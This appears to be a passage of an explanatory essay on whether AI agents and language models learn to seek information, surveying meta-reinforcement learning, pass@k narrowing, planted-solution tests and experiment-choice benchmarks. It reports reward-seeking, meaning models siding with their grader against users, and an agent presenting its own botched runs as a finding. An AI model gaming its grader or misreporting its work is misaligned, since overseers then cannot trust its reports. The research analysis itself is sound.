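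The blocked corridor has to come last, because it shows the player that the side rooms can be useful. The researchers should also keep the rooms closed to a randomly chosen half of the players until that point. If the players with earlier access then reach the reward sooner, their visits taught them something useful before they knew of any use for it. But a very capable program might ignore the rooms throughout and still work out the exits as quickly as the players that had explored, in which case its lack of curiosity would not have put it at a disadvantage, at least in this maze.

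## How to check whether ordinary reward produces exploration

A program may learn to explore without ever being rewarded for exploring. To test this, engineers can train an agent on many related tasks, reward it only for success, and see whether it learns to look around first. Computer scientists call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn a new task.

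With ten visits left, the animal choosing between a known and an unknown patch of food did better if it tried the unknown one first. Suppose engineers train a program on thousands of such pairs of patches, with ten visits to each pair and a reward only for food. The program gets more food on average when it happens to try the unknown patch first and then keeps to the better one, so training strengthens that behaviour without the program having to calculate how useful it is to explore.

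This could fail in several ways. If each pair of patches lasted for only one visit, trying the unknown one would bring in less food on average, and training would discourage it. If the program forgot what it had found, it couldn't return to the better patch. And if training credited each visit only with the food from that visit, it would again discourage trying the unknown patch.

### Treating beliefs as part of the situation

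Theorists have an exact version of this argument, called the Bayes-adaptive formulation. It treats what the agent believes as part of the situation the agent is in. If s is the agent's physical situation and b its beliefs about which task it faces, the most it can expect to earn is

V(s, b) = maxₐ E[r + γV(s′, b′)],

where r is the reward for action a, s′ is the new situation, and b′ is what the agent believes after seeing the result.

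In the patch example, the known patch yields 0.5 units of food per visit. The unknown patch either yields 1 on every visit, with probability 0.4, or never yields anything. With two visits left and no discounting, staying at the known patch yields 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while trying the unknown patch yields an average of 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × (0 + 0.5) = 1.1. Both totals count only food. The first visit to the unknown patch yields only 0.4 on average, but trying it is still better because the result changes b, and so changes what the agent does next. An agent that maximised V would explore exactly as much as its reward justified, and adding a separate term for curiosity would not get it more food.

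Exact solutions to the equation are possible only for small problems, because the number of possible beliefs grows so quickly. A network with a memory can learn an approximation, since its record of past actions and rewards contains everything it needs to work out b. Groups led by Yan Duan and Jane Wang trained recurrent networks this way in 2016. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) credit both groups with showing that such a network can learn to explore from reward alone.

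### Taking the conditions away

Rentschler and Roberts proposed that ordinary reward produces exploration when tasks recur, the agent remembers, and training connects early choices with later rewards. They then removed each condition in turn.

Their agent was a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further to estimate the reward of each available action from its most recent experience. It always took the action with the highest estimate, and it received no bonus for novelty or uncertainty. Its tasks were of two kinds: a bandit with three arms, each giving a reward with its own fixed probability, and Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid, where reaching the goal in t steps earned a reward of 1/t. Each task lasted for a block of episodes, with a fixed chance after every episode that a new task would replace it.

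In the table below, a score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 1 matches an agent that already knows the best actions. Unless the table lists a different value, blocks averaged 30 episodes and the agent could see its last 1,024 tokens.

| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Blocks averaging 10 episodes | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| Blocks averaging 3 episodes | 0.325 | 0.254 |
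| Blocks of 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 tokens | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | Not given |
| No credit for later episodes | Little change | 0.408 |

With nothing removed, the agent beat two standard methods on the bandit: ε-greedy, which scored 0.499, and Thompson sampling, which scored 0.614. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payout for each arm from its current probability estimates and picks the arm with the highest draw, so it often tries arms whose payouts are still uncertain.

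Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or memory. Their scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they measure reward. In bandit blocks of one episode, nothing an agent learns can help it later, so even an agent that explores a lot should score about zero. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, scored −0.066 there. An agent with too little memory also can't benefit from exploring, however much it explores. The low scores show that exploration no longer increased reward, but we would need to count the agent's choices to show that it had stopped exploring.

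The team did look at the agent's choices on Frozen Lake with nothing removed. Across ten runs on one grid, the agent spent about 9% of its time in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% after the seventh, when it mostly kept to paths towards the goal. In some runs it never found the goal. In others it reached the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring, as we would expect if it sought only reward.

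### Exploration that training never credited

In the bandit, the agent kept exploring even after the third condition was removed and training gave an action no credit for rewards in later episodes. By the reasoning about the patches, it should have learned to take whichever arm looked best.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network behaves as if it were doing Thompson sampling. Its estimates vary erratically with the details of its recent experience, much like random draws, and settle down as evidence accumulates. Its choices were indeed close to random at first and became more predictable. The researchers say they have no theory that establishes this mechanism. The substitute worked less well on Frozen Lake, where a good route takes several correct steps, and the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408.

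If the suggestion is right, the bandit agent tried unfamiliar arms because its estimates of them were unreliable, not in order to learn about them. This exploration is useful, but it doesn't meet the definition of information-seeking. An observer who saw only the choices could easily mistake it for curiosity.

The training data raise a further doubt. Rentschler and Roberts generated them beforehand from actions chosen uniformly at random, so the data already covered every arm without the agent having to explore. They also filled the agent's memory with random episodes before each test. The agent still had to learn how to use early results, which random data don't demonstrate, since a random player never settles on the best arm. But the experiment shows that reward can produce exploration when random actions have already supplied the experience needed to discover its benefits. Random actions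 wouldn't help with the door that opens only after 20 correct moves, because the data would almost certainly contain no success.

*MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tried to fill that gap with an explicit reward for information. One network was trained to predict what would happen next from the agent's experience so far, and another was also told which task it was. The exploring policy's intrinsic reward was the first network's error minus the second's, and it also received a share of the task reward. Random noise increases both networks' errors equally, so it adds nothing to the intrinsic reward. In one test, the informed network's average error in a noisy area was 1.312, but the intrinsic reward was −0.006, so the agent stayed away. The method clearly beat earlier ones on simulated robot tasks where rewards were rare. Ordinary reward may be enough to make an agent explore once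 it has experienced the benefits of exploring, but the agent may need a bonus to experience them in the first place.

Some evidence suggests that the effect also appears in worlds larger than bandits and small grids. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes recurrent agents that had to find food and survive in arenas that changed between runs. The agents learned to explore in structured ways and to remember patches of food, much as foraging insects and rodents do.

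### Why rewarding right answers can narrow a model's attempts

Outcome-based training of language models doesn't usually meet the conditions for learning to explore. The model attempts each problem several times, but each attempt has no memory of the others, so a failed attempt can't help a later one and gets no reward for the information it revealed.

This training can also make the model's attempts more alike. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and training samples eight attempts. The chance that none of the eight uses the rarer method is 66%. When that happens, training strengthens only the common method, which makes the rarer one less likely to appear in the next round, although it is just as correct.

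Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For example, if a test has two problems and a model solves them on 50% and 5% of attempts, its pass@1 is 27.5% and its pass@64 is about 98%. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%.

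Real models show a milder version of this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), standard training lowered scores for the variety of a model's answers on all six sets of mathematics problems. On one measure, variety fell from 0.59 to 0.38 for school word problems and from 0.48 to 0.44 for olympiad problems. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which trained models were also ahead at one attempt but behind at many.

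*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that a model's attempts may become more alike because it makes fewer mistakes, uses fewer wordings of the same solution, or has lost a solution that nothing else replaces. Only the last is harmful, and in the paper's tests the models with the most varied output did not reliably perform best.

The narrowing is avoidable. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes it to practice on problems that the model can already solve, which makes its answers more uniform without adding those problems to its range. When the researchers trained a model only on problems where they had seen no success, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above that of the untrained model. Training on easier problems lowered it, with larger drops for easier problems.

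All these studies measure variety among answers, which is exploration only in a limited sense. Variety helps a model find new solutions during training. But a model that writes 64 different proofs hasn't looked anything up or tested anything in the world, so a fall in pass@64 doesn't show that it has become less inclined to seek information.

### Bonuses and second attempts

Some researchers have added exploration bonuses to this kind of training. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a model extra reward for final answers that it has rarely reached, much as a count bonus rewards a game-playing agent for unfamiliar screens. Counting final answers works because a model usually reaches only a few of them, even though it may word a solution in endless ways. The bonus improved pass@k for every k tested. So far the method applies only to single-reply problems with checkable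 answers.

A bonus for rare answers also rewards rare mistakes, so *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) rewards variety only among correct solutions. Other methods listed in *OrderGrad* (2026) give extra weight to unlikely attempts that succeed, or penalise confident answers that disagree with the majority. All three methods keep a model's solutions varied, but none gives it an incentive to seek information before it answers.

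Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, supplied such a reason without any bonus, by changing what a failed attempt could earn:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. If it fails, it writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next.
3. It starts the same task again, with its earlier attempts and notes in view. It has three attempts in all.
4. Training credits each attempt with its own reward, plus 0.6 times the reward of the next attempt and 0.36 times that of the one after.

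A failed first attempt that leads to success on the second therefore earns 0.6, instead of the zero it would earn in ordinary training. Succeeding on the first attempt still earns 1, so the model has no incentive to explore when its first attempt would succeed anyway.

The team compared this with ordinary training on the same number of attempts, using a small model, Qwen3-4B. Success rates were higher by 11 percentage points in the box-pushing game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper, and 19 in a simulated online shop. In Minesweeper, the model also kept more of its original variety in where it clicked.

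The gain in Sokoban is a reason not to credit all the improvement to exploration. A Sokoban player can see the whole board from the start, so the model probably improved there by learning from its own bad plans rather than by discovering hidden information. The gains were larger in the other two tasks, which do hide information. Only the model trained across attempts had practised using notes on its failures, and that practice may explain part of the gain in all three tasks.

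### Would varied training favour looking things up?

Training on many different tasks may strengthen a habit that helps across them, even though nobody rewards the habit itself. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments. The paper focuses mainly on reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that.

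*Physics of RL* illustrates the intuition with an earlier toy model. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds of practice. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be practiced in all 1,000. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets ten rounds, while a strategy that carries over between environments can still benefit from all 1,000. The post describes several of the model's assumptions as unrealistic, including that practicing local tricks does nothing to improve the general strategy.

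Evidence about reward-seeking itself is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 and found that later versions sided more with their grader against users or developers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after its outcome-based training and found no such effect.

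Reading the instructions, opening a file before editing it and running a test are also useful in many tasks, so varied training should favour information-seeking too. This is an inference from the framework, not one of its reported results. A note in *Physics of RL* partly supports this inference, saying that much of the discussion could apply to any pattern of thought that helps in a large enough part of training.

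Suppose a model looks something up in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those attempts and 40% of the others. If each kind of attempt becomes more common in proportion to its success, the share with lookups rises to 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.44, or about 27%, after one round. If both kinds succeeded equally often, the share would stay at 20%, and if the model never looked anything up, it would stay at zero. In a simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) confirmed that a trait can become more common merely because it accompanies good actions, even if it doesn't affect the reward. An increase in lookups during training therefore doesn't prove that the lookups helped, because careful attempts might contain more of them and succeed for other reasons.

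### Removing every payoff

Suppose an agent has learned to seek information because doing so led to reward. It may use looking as a tactic and drop it when there is nothing to gain, or it may have acquired something closer to a motive. To find out, researchers can remove every payoff from information and see whether the agent still looks:

1. Train the agent on tasks in which it can pay a little to reveal a hidden fact, and the fact often helps it choose. Record how often it pays.
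2. Stop training. Give it similar tasks in which the fact can't affect its reward, and make this plain, for instance by announcing that the next choice is the last and showing which option is best.
3. Add a second button with the same price and position that reveals nothing.
4. Vary the price, including a price of zero.

Announcing that a choice is the last one matters because a block in Rentschler and Roberts's bandit could end after any episode, so the agent never knew that a choice was its last and always had some reason to keep learning. The researchers would also have to check that the agent understood the announcement, by confirming that it took the option shown as best.

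The blank button helps distinguish information-seeking from erratic choices. Suppose the agent gave up reward to learn the fact in 40% of the training tasks. If it now presses the informative button 12% of the time and the blank one 11%, it sought information in training as a way to earn reward, and the remaining presses are mostly noise. If the figures are 35% and 11%, the agent is still choosing information that it can't use.

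Even then, the agent might only be repeating a movement that used to earn reward. The researchers could offer the same useless fact by an unfamiliar route, such as a question typed to an assistant instead of a button. A general tendency to find things out should carry over to the new route, but a habit of pressing the button shouldn't. An agent that still sought the fact would fit the middle claim, that a mind gathers information with no known use. It would support the strong claim only if it kept seeking the fact when doing so meant a real loss.

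It would help to run the same test on a second agent given an intrinsic reward for information gain. If that agent also ignored the useless facts, the test would be too insensitive to detect curiosity.

Resuming training with the payoff still missing would reveal more. If each look reduces the task reward, training should gradually eliminate looking that was only a learned tactic, whereas an intrinsic reward large enough to offset the loss would sustain it. If looking carries no penalty, an agent might keep doing it indefinitely out of habit, so persistence would be weak evidence of an intrinsic reward.

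## How to check whether language models seek information unasked

Language models are harder to judge than agents trained only on bandit tasks or mazes. They learn most of what they know in pretraining, and developers then train them further to do tasks and to talk in a particular way. Each stage could make a model seek information, or just make it sound as though it does.

### What pretraining rewards

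Pretraining penalises a model only for failing to predict the next token. The model can't skip a dull page, reread a difficult one or ask the writer what they meant, so it makes no choices about what to observe that training could strengthen.

The model still learns a lot about how people find things out, because people write about it. Suppose someone posts on a forum that their car won't start, and a mechanic replies, "Is it clicking?" A model that knows what mechanics ask might give "clicking" a probability of one in four, for a penalty of 2 bits, while a model that doesn't might give it one in a thousand, for a penalty of about 10 bits. Training therefore rewards knowing which question a mechanic would ask, but not wanting the answer, since the rest of the thread is the same whatever the model predicts.

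The same model can also continue a reply from someone who asks nothing and tells the owner to call a garage. Which of the two it imitates depends on the prompt and later training. Training on finished writing may also teach it little about how much searching people do, because a repair manual describes the fault and the remedy but leaves out the hour someone spent looking for the fault.

A developer can let a model choose its own training material. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes a model at a company called Induction Labs that explored a computer terminal and trained on what it found. The model reportedly beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal test it hadn't trained on, though the article is rather promotional. The company built in the exploration, so the experiment doesn't show that a model will explore when nobody has arranged it.

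### Slot machines and clarifying questions

An early test of exploration, *Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), described simple bandit problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and let them choose. Only one of the many set-ups produced satisfactory exploration. In that set-up, GPT-4 was asked to reason step by step and given a summary of its results instead of the raw record. These models are now very old, and GPT-6 Astra has since found its way through the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But the result suggests that a model may fail to explore because it keeps poor track of what it has seen, rather than because it lacks any tendency to look.

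A chatbot can also seek information by asking the user. Suppose someone asks for sales by quarter without saying whether the company's year starts in January or April, and the model has a 60% chance of guessing correctly. If developers score only the first reply during training, guessing earns 0.6 on average and asking earns nothing, so training discourages questions. If they score the finished conversation and subtract 0.1 for the user's trouble, asking and then answering correctly earns 0.9. A model that never asks may therefore have learned not to from how it was scored.

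A question like this is obviously useful, so it supports only the weak claim. A curious model would sometimes ask questions whose answers don't affect the task.

### An answer left in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use valuable information that they come across without looking for it. They took three existing sets of tasks and planted a complete solution to each task where the model was likely to see it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the model's working folder. In AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps), it was an extra command that, according to the help page, "returns the complete solution to this task".

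The researchers counted a solution as seen when its name or description appeared in the output of one of the model's actions. They counted it as used when the model then issued a command that mentioned it, even if the command only opened the file.

| Tasks | Runs in which the model saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
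| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the open Chinese model GLM-4.7, and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning that the researchers had trained further on terminal tasks. None was among the strongest models of late 2026, for which the figures may not hold.

Gpt-oss-120b could have solved many more tasks by opening the file, which takes a single command. On Terminal-Bench, it solved 44.5% of tasks when no solution was planted, 55.9% when one was, and 81.7% when the prompt also told it to find the file and run it.

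The Terminal-Bench figures also overstate how much the models explore unasked, because the standard prompt told them to investigate every file they discovered. Without any instruction to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%. The prompt that made it use the solution most often also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solution. Success rose from 40% to 44.5%, so exploring was useful in ordinary work too.

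With more reasoning, gpt-oss-120b used more of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench, from 18% at low effort to 37% at medium and 46% at high. But in AppWorld, it hardly ever used the solution at any level of effort.

Giving a model more tools had the opposite effect. With one of the two programs that connected models to a computer, gpt-oss-120b used about 18% of the solutions it saw in SWE-Bench when it had only a command line, and about 9% when it also had a tool for editing files. Engländer and colleagues suggest that a model with a dedicated tool goes straight to using it instead of examining its surroundings. The tool also made the model much better at the tasks, so it had less need for a ready-made solution, though it still failed about half of them.

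Narrow training had a similar drawback. The researchers trained some copies of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks alone, and others on a broader range of terminal tasks. On the original AppWorld tasks, the narrowly trained copies succeeded on 44% of single attempts, compared with 35% for the others. Given ten attempts, they solved slightly fewer tasks, 62% compared with 64%. When the researchers planted solutions, the narrowly trained copies used them at least once in ten attempts on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the others. The narrow training seems to have taught the models a reliable routine and made them less likely to depart from it.

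Engländer's team then tried three kinds of training meant to make a model respond to what it came across. In one, files disappeared partway through a task and later came back. None of the three made models use the planted solutions more often. A well-timed message worked better. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, just after it saw the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, it used the solution in 53% of runs.

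### Were the models avoiding something that looked like cheating?

The models may have left the solutions unused for reasons other than a lack of curiosity. Developers train models not to cheat on their tasks, so the models could have noticed the solutions and avoided them because of that training.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether models deliberately avoided solutions by having GLM-4.7 classify what each model wrote in the three turns after it saw a solution it never used. GLM-4.7 found no case in which a model suspected a trap, and it attributed only 0.2–4.9% of cases to a preference for solving the task independently. Mostly the models didn't mention the solution, though on Terminal-Bench gpt-oss-120b mentioned it but didn't investigate it in 45% of these cases. The check could have missed some deliberate avoidance, because it had no category for a model that thought using the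 solution would be cheating, and a model can follow a rule without writing it down.

A test that changed the file's name provides better evidence. The researchers put the solution in README.md, the usual name for a project's introductory notes. That name doesn't suggest cheating, but gpt-oss-120b used the file in 37.5% of runs, almost the same as the 37.1% for solution.sh. A reluctance to cheat therefore probably explains little of the gap on Terminal-Bench.

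It might explain much more in AppWorld, where the command's description made clear what it did and the models used it least. The researchers ran no version there with an innocent name. Models do follow a planted solution when the prompt tells them to, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, because the instruction also gives them permission.

This affects the weak claim, because a mind that does well while ignoring useful information would be a counterexample. In AppWorld, GLM-4.7 solved 63% of the original tasks. When a command that gave the solution was available, the model saw it in every run, used it in 0.3% of them, and solved 62% of the tasks. If the model failed to take notice of the command, it comes close to being a counterexample, although solving 62% of the tasks is only a modest success. If it was obeying a rule against cheating, using the command had a downside that the researchers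 hadn't counted, and the weak claim still holds.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting information that is helpful but plainly legitimate, such as a colleague's note that one of the company's address lists is out of date. To test for curiosity, they could add something odd but irrelevant to the task, such as a log whose dates run backwards, next to an ordinary log of the same length, and see whether the model opens the odd log more often.

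### Models that choose good experiments

A much more favourable picture comes from newer models working on research problems. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code:

1. The model receives a problem in AI research, such as selecting the data to train a language model on. It has up to 40 hours of running time on one powerful chip.
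2. It describes an experiment in words.
3. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result.
4. The first model decides what to try next, and continues until the time runs out.

The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work on the eight problems under the same conditions as the models, with at least two experts on each problem. They then compared the models with the best human attempt at each one. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needed 20, the model counted as twice as efficient.

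Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did on average. Running an experiment is a clear case of acting to learn something, so a current model can seek information better than very capable people. But the researchers had given Opus 5.5 both the problem and a score to aim for, so it always had a use for what it learned.

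Another of their experiments comes closer to information-seeking that nobody requested. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and removed the examples that models normally used to check their progress. Two older models, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5, then built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data chosen to resemble the hidden examples. Both models became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models evidently sought a measure of progress even when none was supplied, but they were still trying to do well on the hidden score.

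Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later dismissed any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. If repeats of the same experiment differ by 0.5 points, a single gain of 0.3 points is no reason to prefer a new method, and a researcher who wanted to know whether it worked would test it again.

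Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality. They found none with a component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none among the human solutions either, so this result doesn't distinguish the models from the experts.

### Models that stop too early

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, including planning research projects and running pilot experiments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of its employees. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

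*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that shows what a lack of curiosity might look like in a language model. GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what those models could do. Opening a few of the empty runs would probably have revealed the mistake. Because the task called for a correct result, this was a failure to seek useful information, which is a more basic fault than a lack of idle interest.

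These findings are consistent with TasteVal. In TasteVal, a model can see the score of its first attempt and has 40 hours to try to improve it. A research plan has no such score. Current models may keep investigating when feedback shows there is more to gain, but stop too soon when they have to notice a problem themselves. This is only a likely explanation, because the two tests also used different tasks and mostly different models.

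Even with a score to guide them, agents can settle too soon on one family of ideas. Papailiopoulos (2026) reports in *Fork-and-Flush* that separate runs of the same agent on the same problem often levelled off at very different scores, and that much more computing didn't close the gaps. The remedy was to copy the agent several times partway through a run, keeping the files but clearing the conversation, and later continue from the copy with the best score. Over 13 long tasks, this improved the average score by 44% compared with taking the best of several independent runs with the same total computing. The agents could evidently find better ideas in the same files once their earlier conversation was gone.

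Finding a new method is harder still. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to discover a training improvement as large as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The shortfall could reflect a lack of ability as much as a lack of curiosity, since a person can be very curious about a problem and never solve it.

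### Five requirements for a curious agent

So far the tests have looked at what models do. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, instead ask how a system has to work before anyone should call it curious. Jürgen Schmidhuber is one of the paper's authors, and its requirements owe a lot to his work on rewarding machines for learning. The first four define a curious agent, and the fifth applies only when nobody has told the agent what to investigate:

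1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Those predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, which is the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at once.
5. It decides for itself what is worth predicting.

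An agent investigating a new material could generate many different ideas, test them in any order and add the failures to its notes. Amayuelas and colleagues call this stochastic exploration, because the agent has no view about which experiment would teach it most. A curious agent would keep several rival theories of the material and run the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It would then use the result to revise the theories and choose the next experiment.

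They conclude that current language-model agents explore stochastically and aren't curious, for reasons that vary by system. Researchers call some methods curiosity-driven, but these reward a model for producing unusual text, which doesn't show how the world responds. Some agents store notes on past failures but don't choose their next action for what it might teach them. Others make real discoveries but fail the fifth requirement because people set the problems for them.

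The verdict doesn't rule out such agents. Amayuelas and colleagues say that a system called WorldLLM illustrates the first four requirements without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It keeps theories about its surroundings in ordinary language, revises them based on what happens, and explores without any task reward. Rewarding prediction error worked best, while rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate, as it was for the agent watching coin flips.

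The fifth requirement is the least well met. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. That is a very high standard. A child who asks why the sky is blue has also chosen what to investigate, and few people would deny that the child is curious just because a professor asks better questions.

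### Is learning within a conversation enough?

These agents may do more than sample, because they may already learn from their surroundings in the way that curiosity requires. A language model's weights don't change while it works, but its predictions do, because every observation becomes part of the text it bases them on. If that text shows that a program crashed on a file with an accented letter in its name, the model will predict a crash on the next such file. Some researchers describe this as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the model narrows down which of many familiar situations it is in.

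Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this for the first two requirements. They reply that the model still doesn't choose actions to improve its predictions, and loses what it has learned when the observations leave the context window.

The second part of the reply is weaker. Many agents save notes to a file and read them later, and the copies in *Fork-and-Flush* started with an empty conversation but carried on from their predecessors' files. It is also unclear why curiosity should need lasting memory. Someone with severe amnesia who asked what was in a parcel and listened to the answer with interest would still seem to have been curious, even if they forgot it ten minutes later.

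A model with fixed weights need not explore at random, because a fixed rule can seek information very efficiently if it responds in the right way to the record of past results. The Gittins index, for instance, is one unchanging rule applied to a growing record of wins and losses. The agents that learned to explore from ordinary task reward also had fixed weights when researchers tested them.

The third requirement is therefore the important one, since it concerns why the agent acts. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing it by having the agent choose between actions that are about equally good for its task but differ in how much they would reveal. A curious agent should prefer the more revealing action, and the preference should disappear when researchers switch off its internal reward for learning.

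An ordinary language model has no separate reward of that kind to switch off. Researchers could still carry out the first half of the test and then remove any benefit from having the information, as with an agent trained on bandits. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that when the relevant processes may be hidden inside a model, researchers should conclude that curiosity has not been demonstrated, not that it is absent. This is more cautious than their main conclusion and fits the evidence better. Opus 5.5 clearly chose informative experiments, but all of them also helped its score.

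### Why a model's own word is weak evidence

Asking a model whether it is curious is not a reliable check. Chatbots often say that a topic fascinates them, and some say they are curious by nature, but a model could produce such remarks after pretraining alone, because its training text contains many similar remarks by people.

Developers also train models to talk this way. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that the company began "character training" with Claude 3 to develop traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The model writes messages a user might send on a relevant subject, produces several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the desired character. Further training makes replies like the high-ranking ones more likely.

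After such training, a model's statement that it is curious is very weak evidence that it is. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a real motive to find things out. Suppose also that a model with this motive will say it is curious 98% of the time, and that a model without it will say so 95% of the time because of its training. The statement should then raise our estimate only from 20% to about 20.5%. A denial would be just as uninformative from a model trained to say that it has no interests of its own.

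A friendly question at the end of a reply has the same weakness as evidence. A model that asks what got you interested in beekeeping may be doing so because similar replies scored well in training. Stronger evidence would come from a model that could ask only three questions, needed all three for its task, and still used one to ask about beekeeping.

A trait produced by training can still be real. Animals didn't choose the motives natural selection gave them, and we don't call a monkey's curiosity an imitation for that reason. Training a model to talk like a curious person could also change what it does, since curious people in books and on forums open odd files and check strange results. Anthropic or another developer could test this by giving the same tasks to two versions of a model, one with character training and one without. The tasks would include useless files, some odd and some ordinary,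 and opening any of them would use up part of a limited budget. If the version with character training opened more odd files than the other version did, and more odd files than ordinary ones, the training would have affected its behaviour as well as its conversation.
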